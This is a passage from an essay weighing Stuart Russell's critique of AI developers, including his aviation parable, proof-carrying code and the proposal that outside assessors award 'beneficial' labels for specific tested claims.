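Critics also doubt that companies' conduct matches their aims. In his 2024 talk, Russell cited a letter in which former OpenAI employees described the company as racing recklessly for dominance. Their account doesn't show that any particular product did harm. A stronger argument starts from a claim Russell says he keeps hearing in debates about regulation, that developers couldn't comply with a rule requiring them to state with high confidence that their systems are safe. If that is true, they can't be confident that the systems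 are beneficial either, because a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh many small gains.

Russell blames the technology that companies chose, and illustrates this with an imaginary history of aviation in which the industry breeds larger and larger birds instead of building aeroplanes. When it asks the regulator to certify them for passengers, the regulator replies that in every test the birds have eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. The breeders then lobby Congress to abolish the rules. The story is a fair warning about companies choosing their own judge, but it represents their choice of technology less fairly, because the aeroplane already existed, whereas Russell admitted in the same talk that nobody could yet throw away ChatGPT and buy a machine that solves assistance games.

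Developers could not simply declare their software safe if computers checked it before running it. Russell favours proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof of its own properties. The hardware checks the proof and blocks the program if the proof fails, so no official has to issue a certificate. But the hardware can check only properties that somebody has specified exactly, such as never writing to certain files, and nobody has specified "beneficial" that precisely.

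The danger of self-awarded labels is greatest for the third definition, but it also affects the second. If the field called itself the study of beneficial machines, every product from it would get some credit for being beneficial. Developers have much less to gain from calling a product AI when the test for what counts as AI is neutral.

The word "beneficial" could still be useful on a product if an outside assessor awarded it for a specific claim. For System B in the earlier two-clinic example, the claim would be that village nurses made 20 more correct decisions per 100 patients with it than with their previous tool. The claim would also include the assessor's name and the date of the trial. Other nurses could then check whether their own clinic was similar enough for the result to apply.
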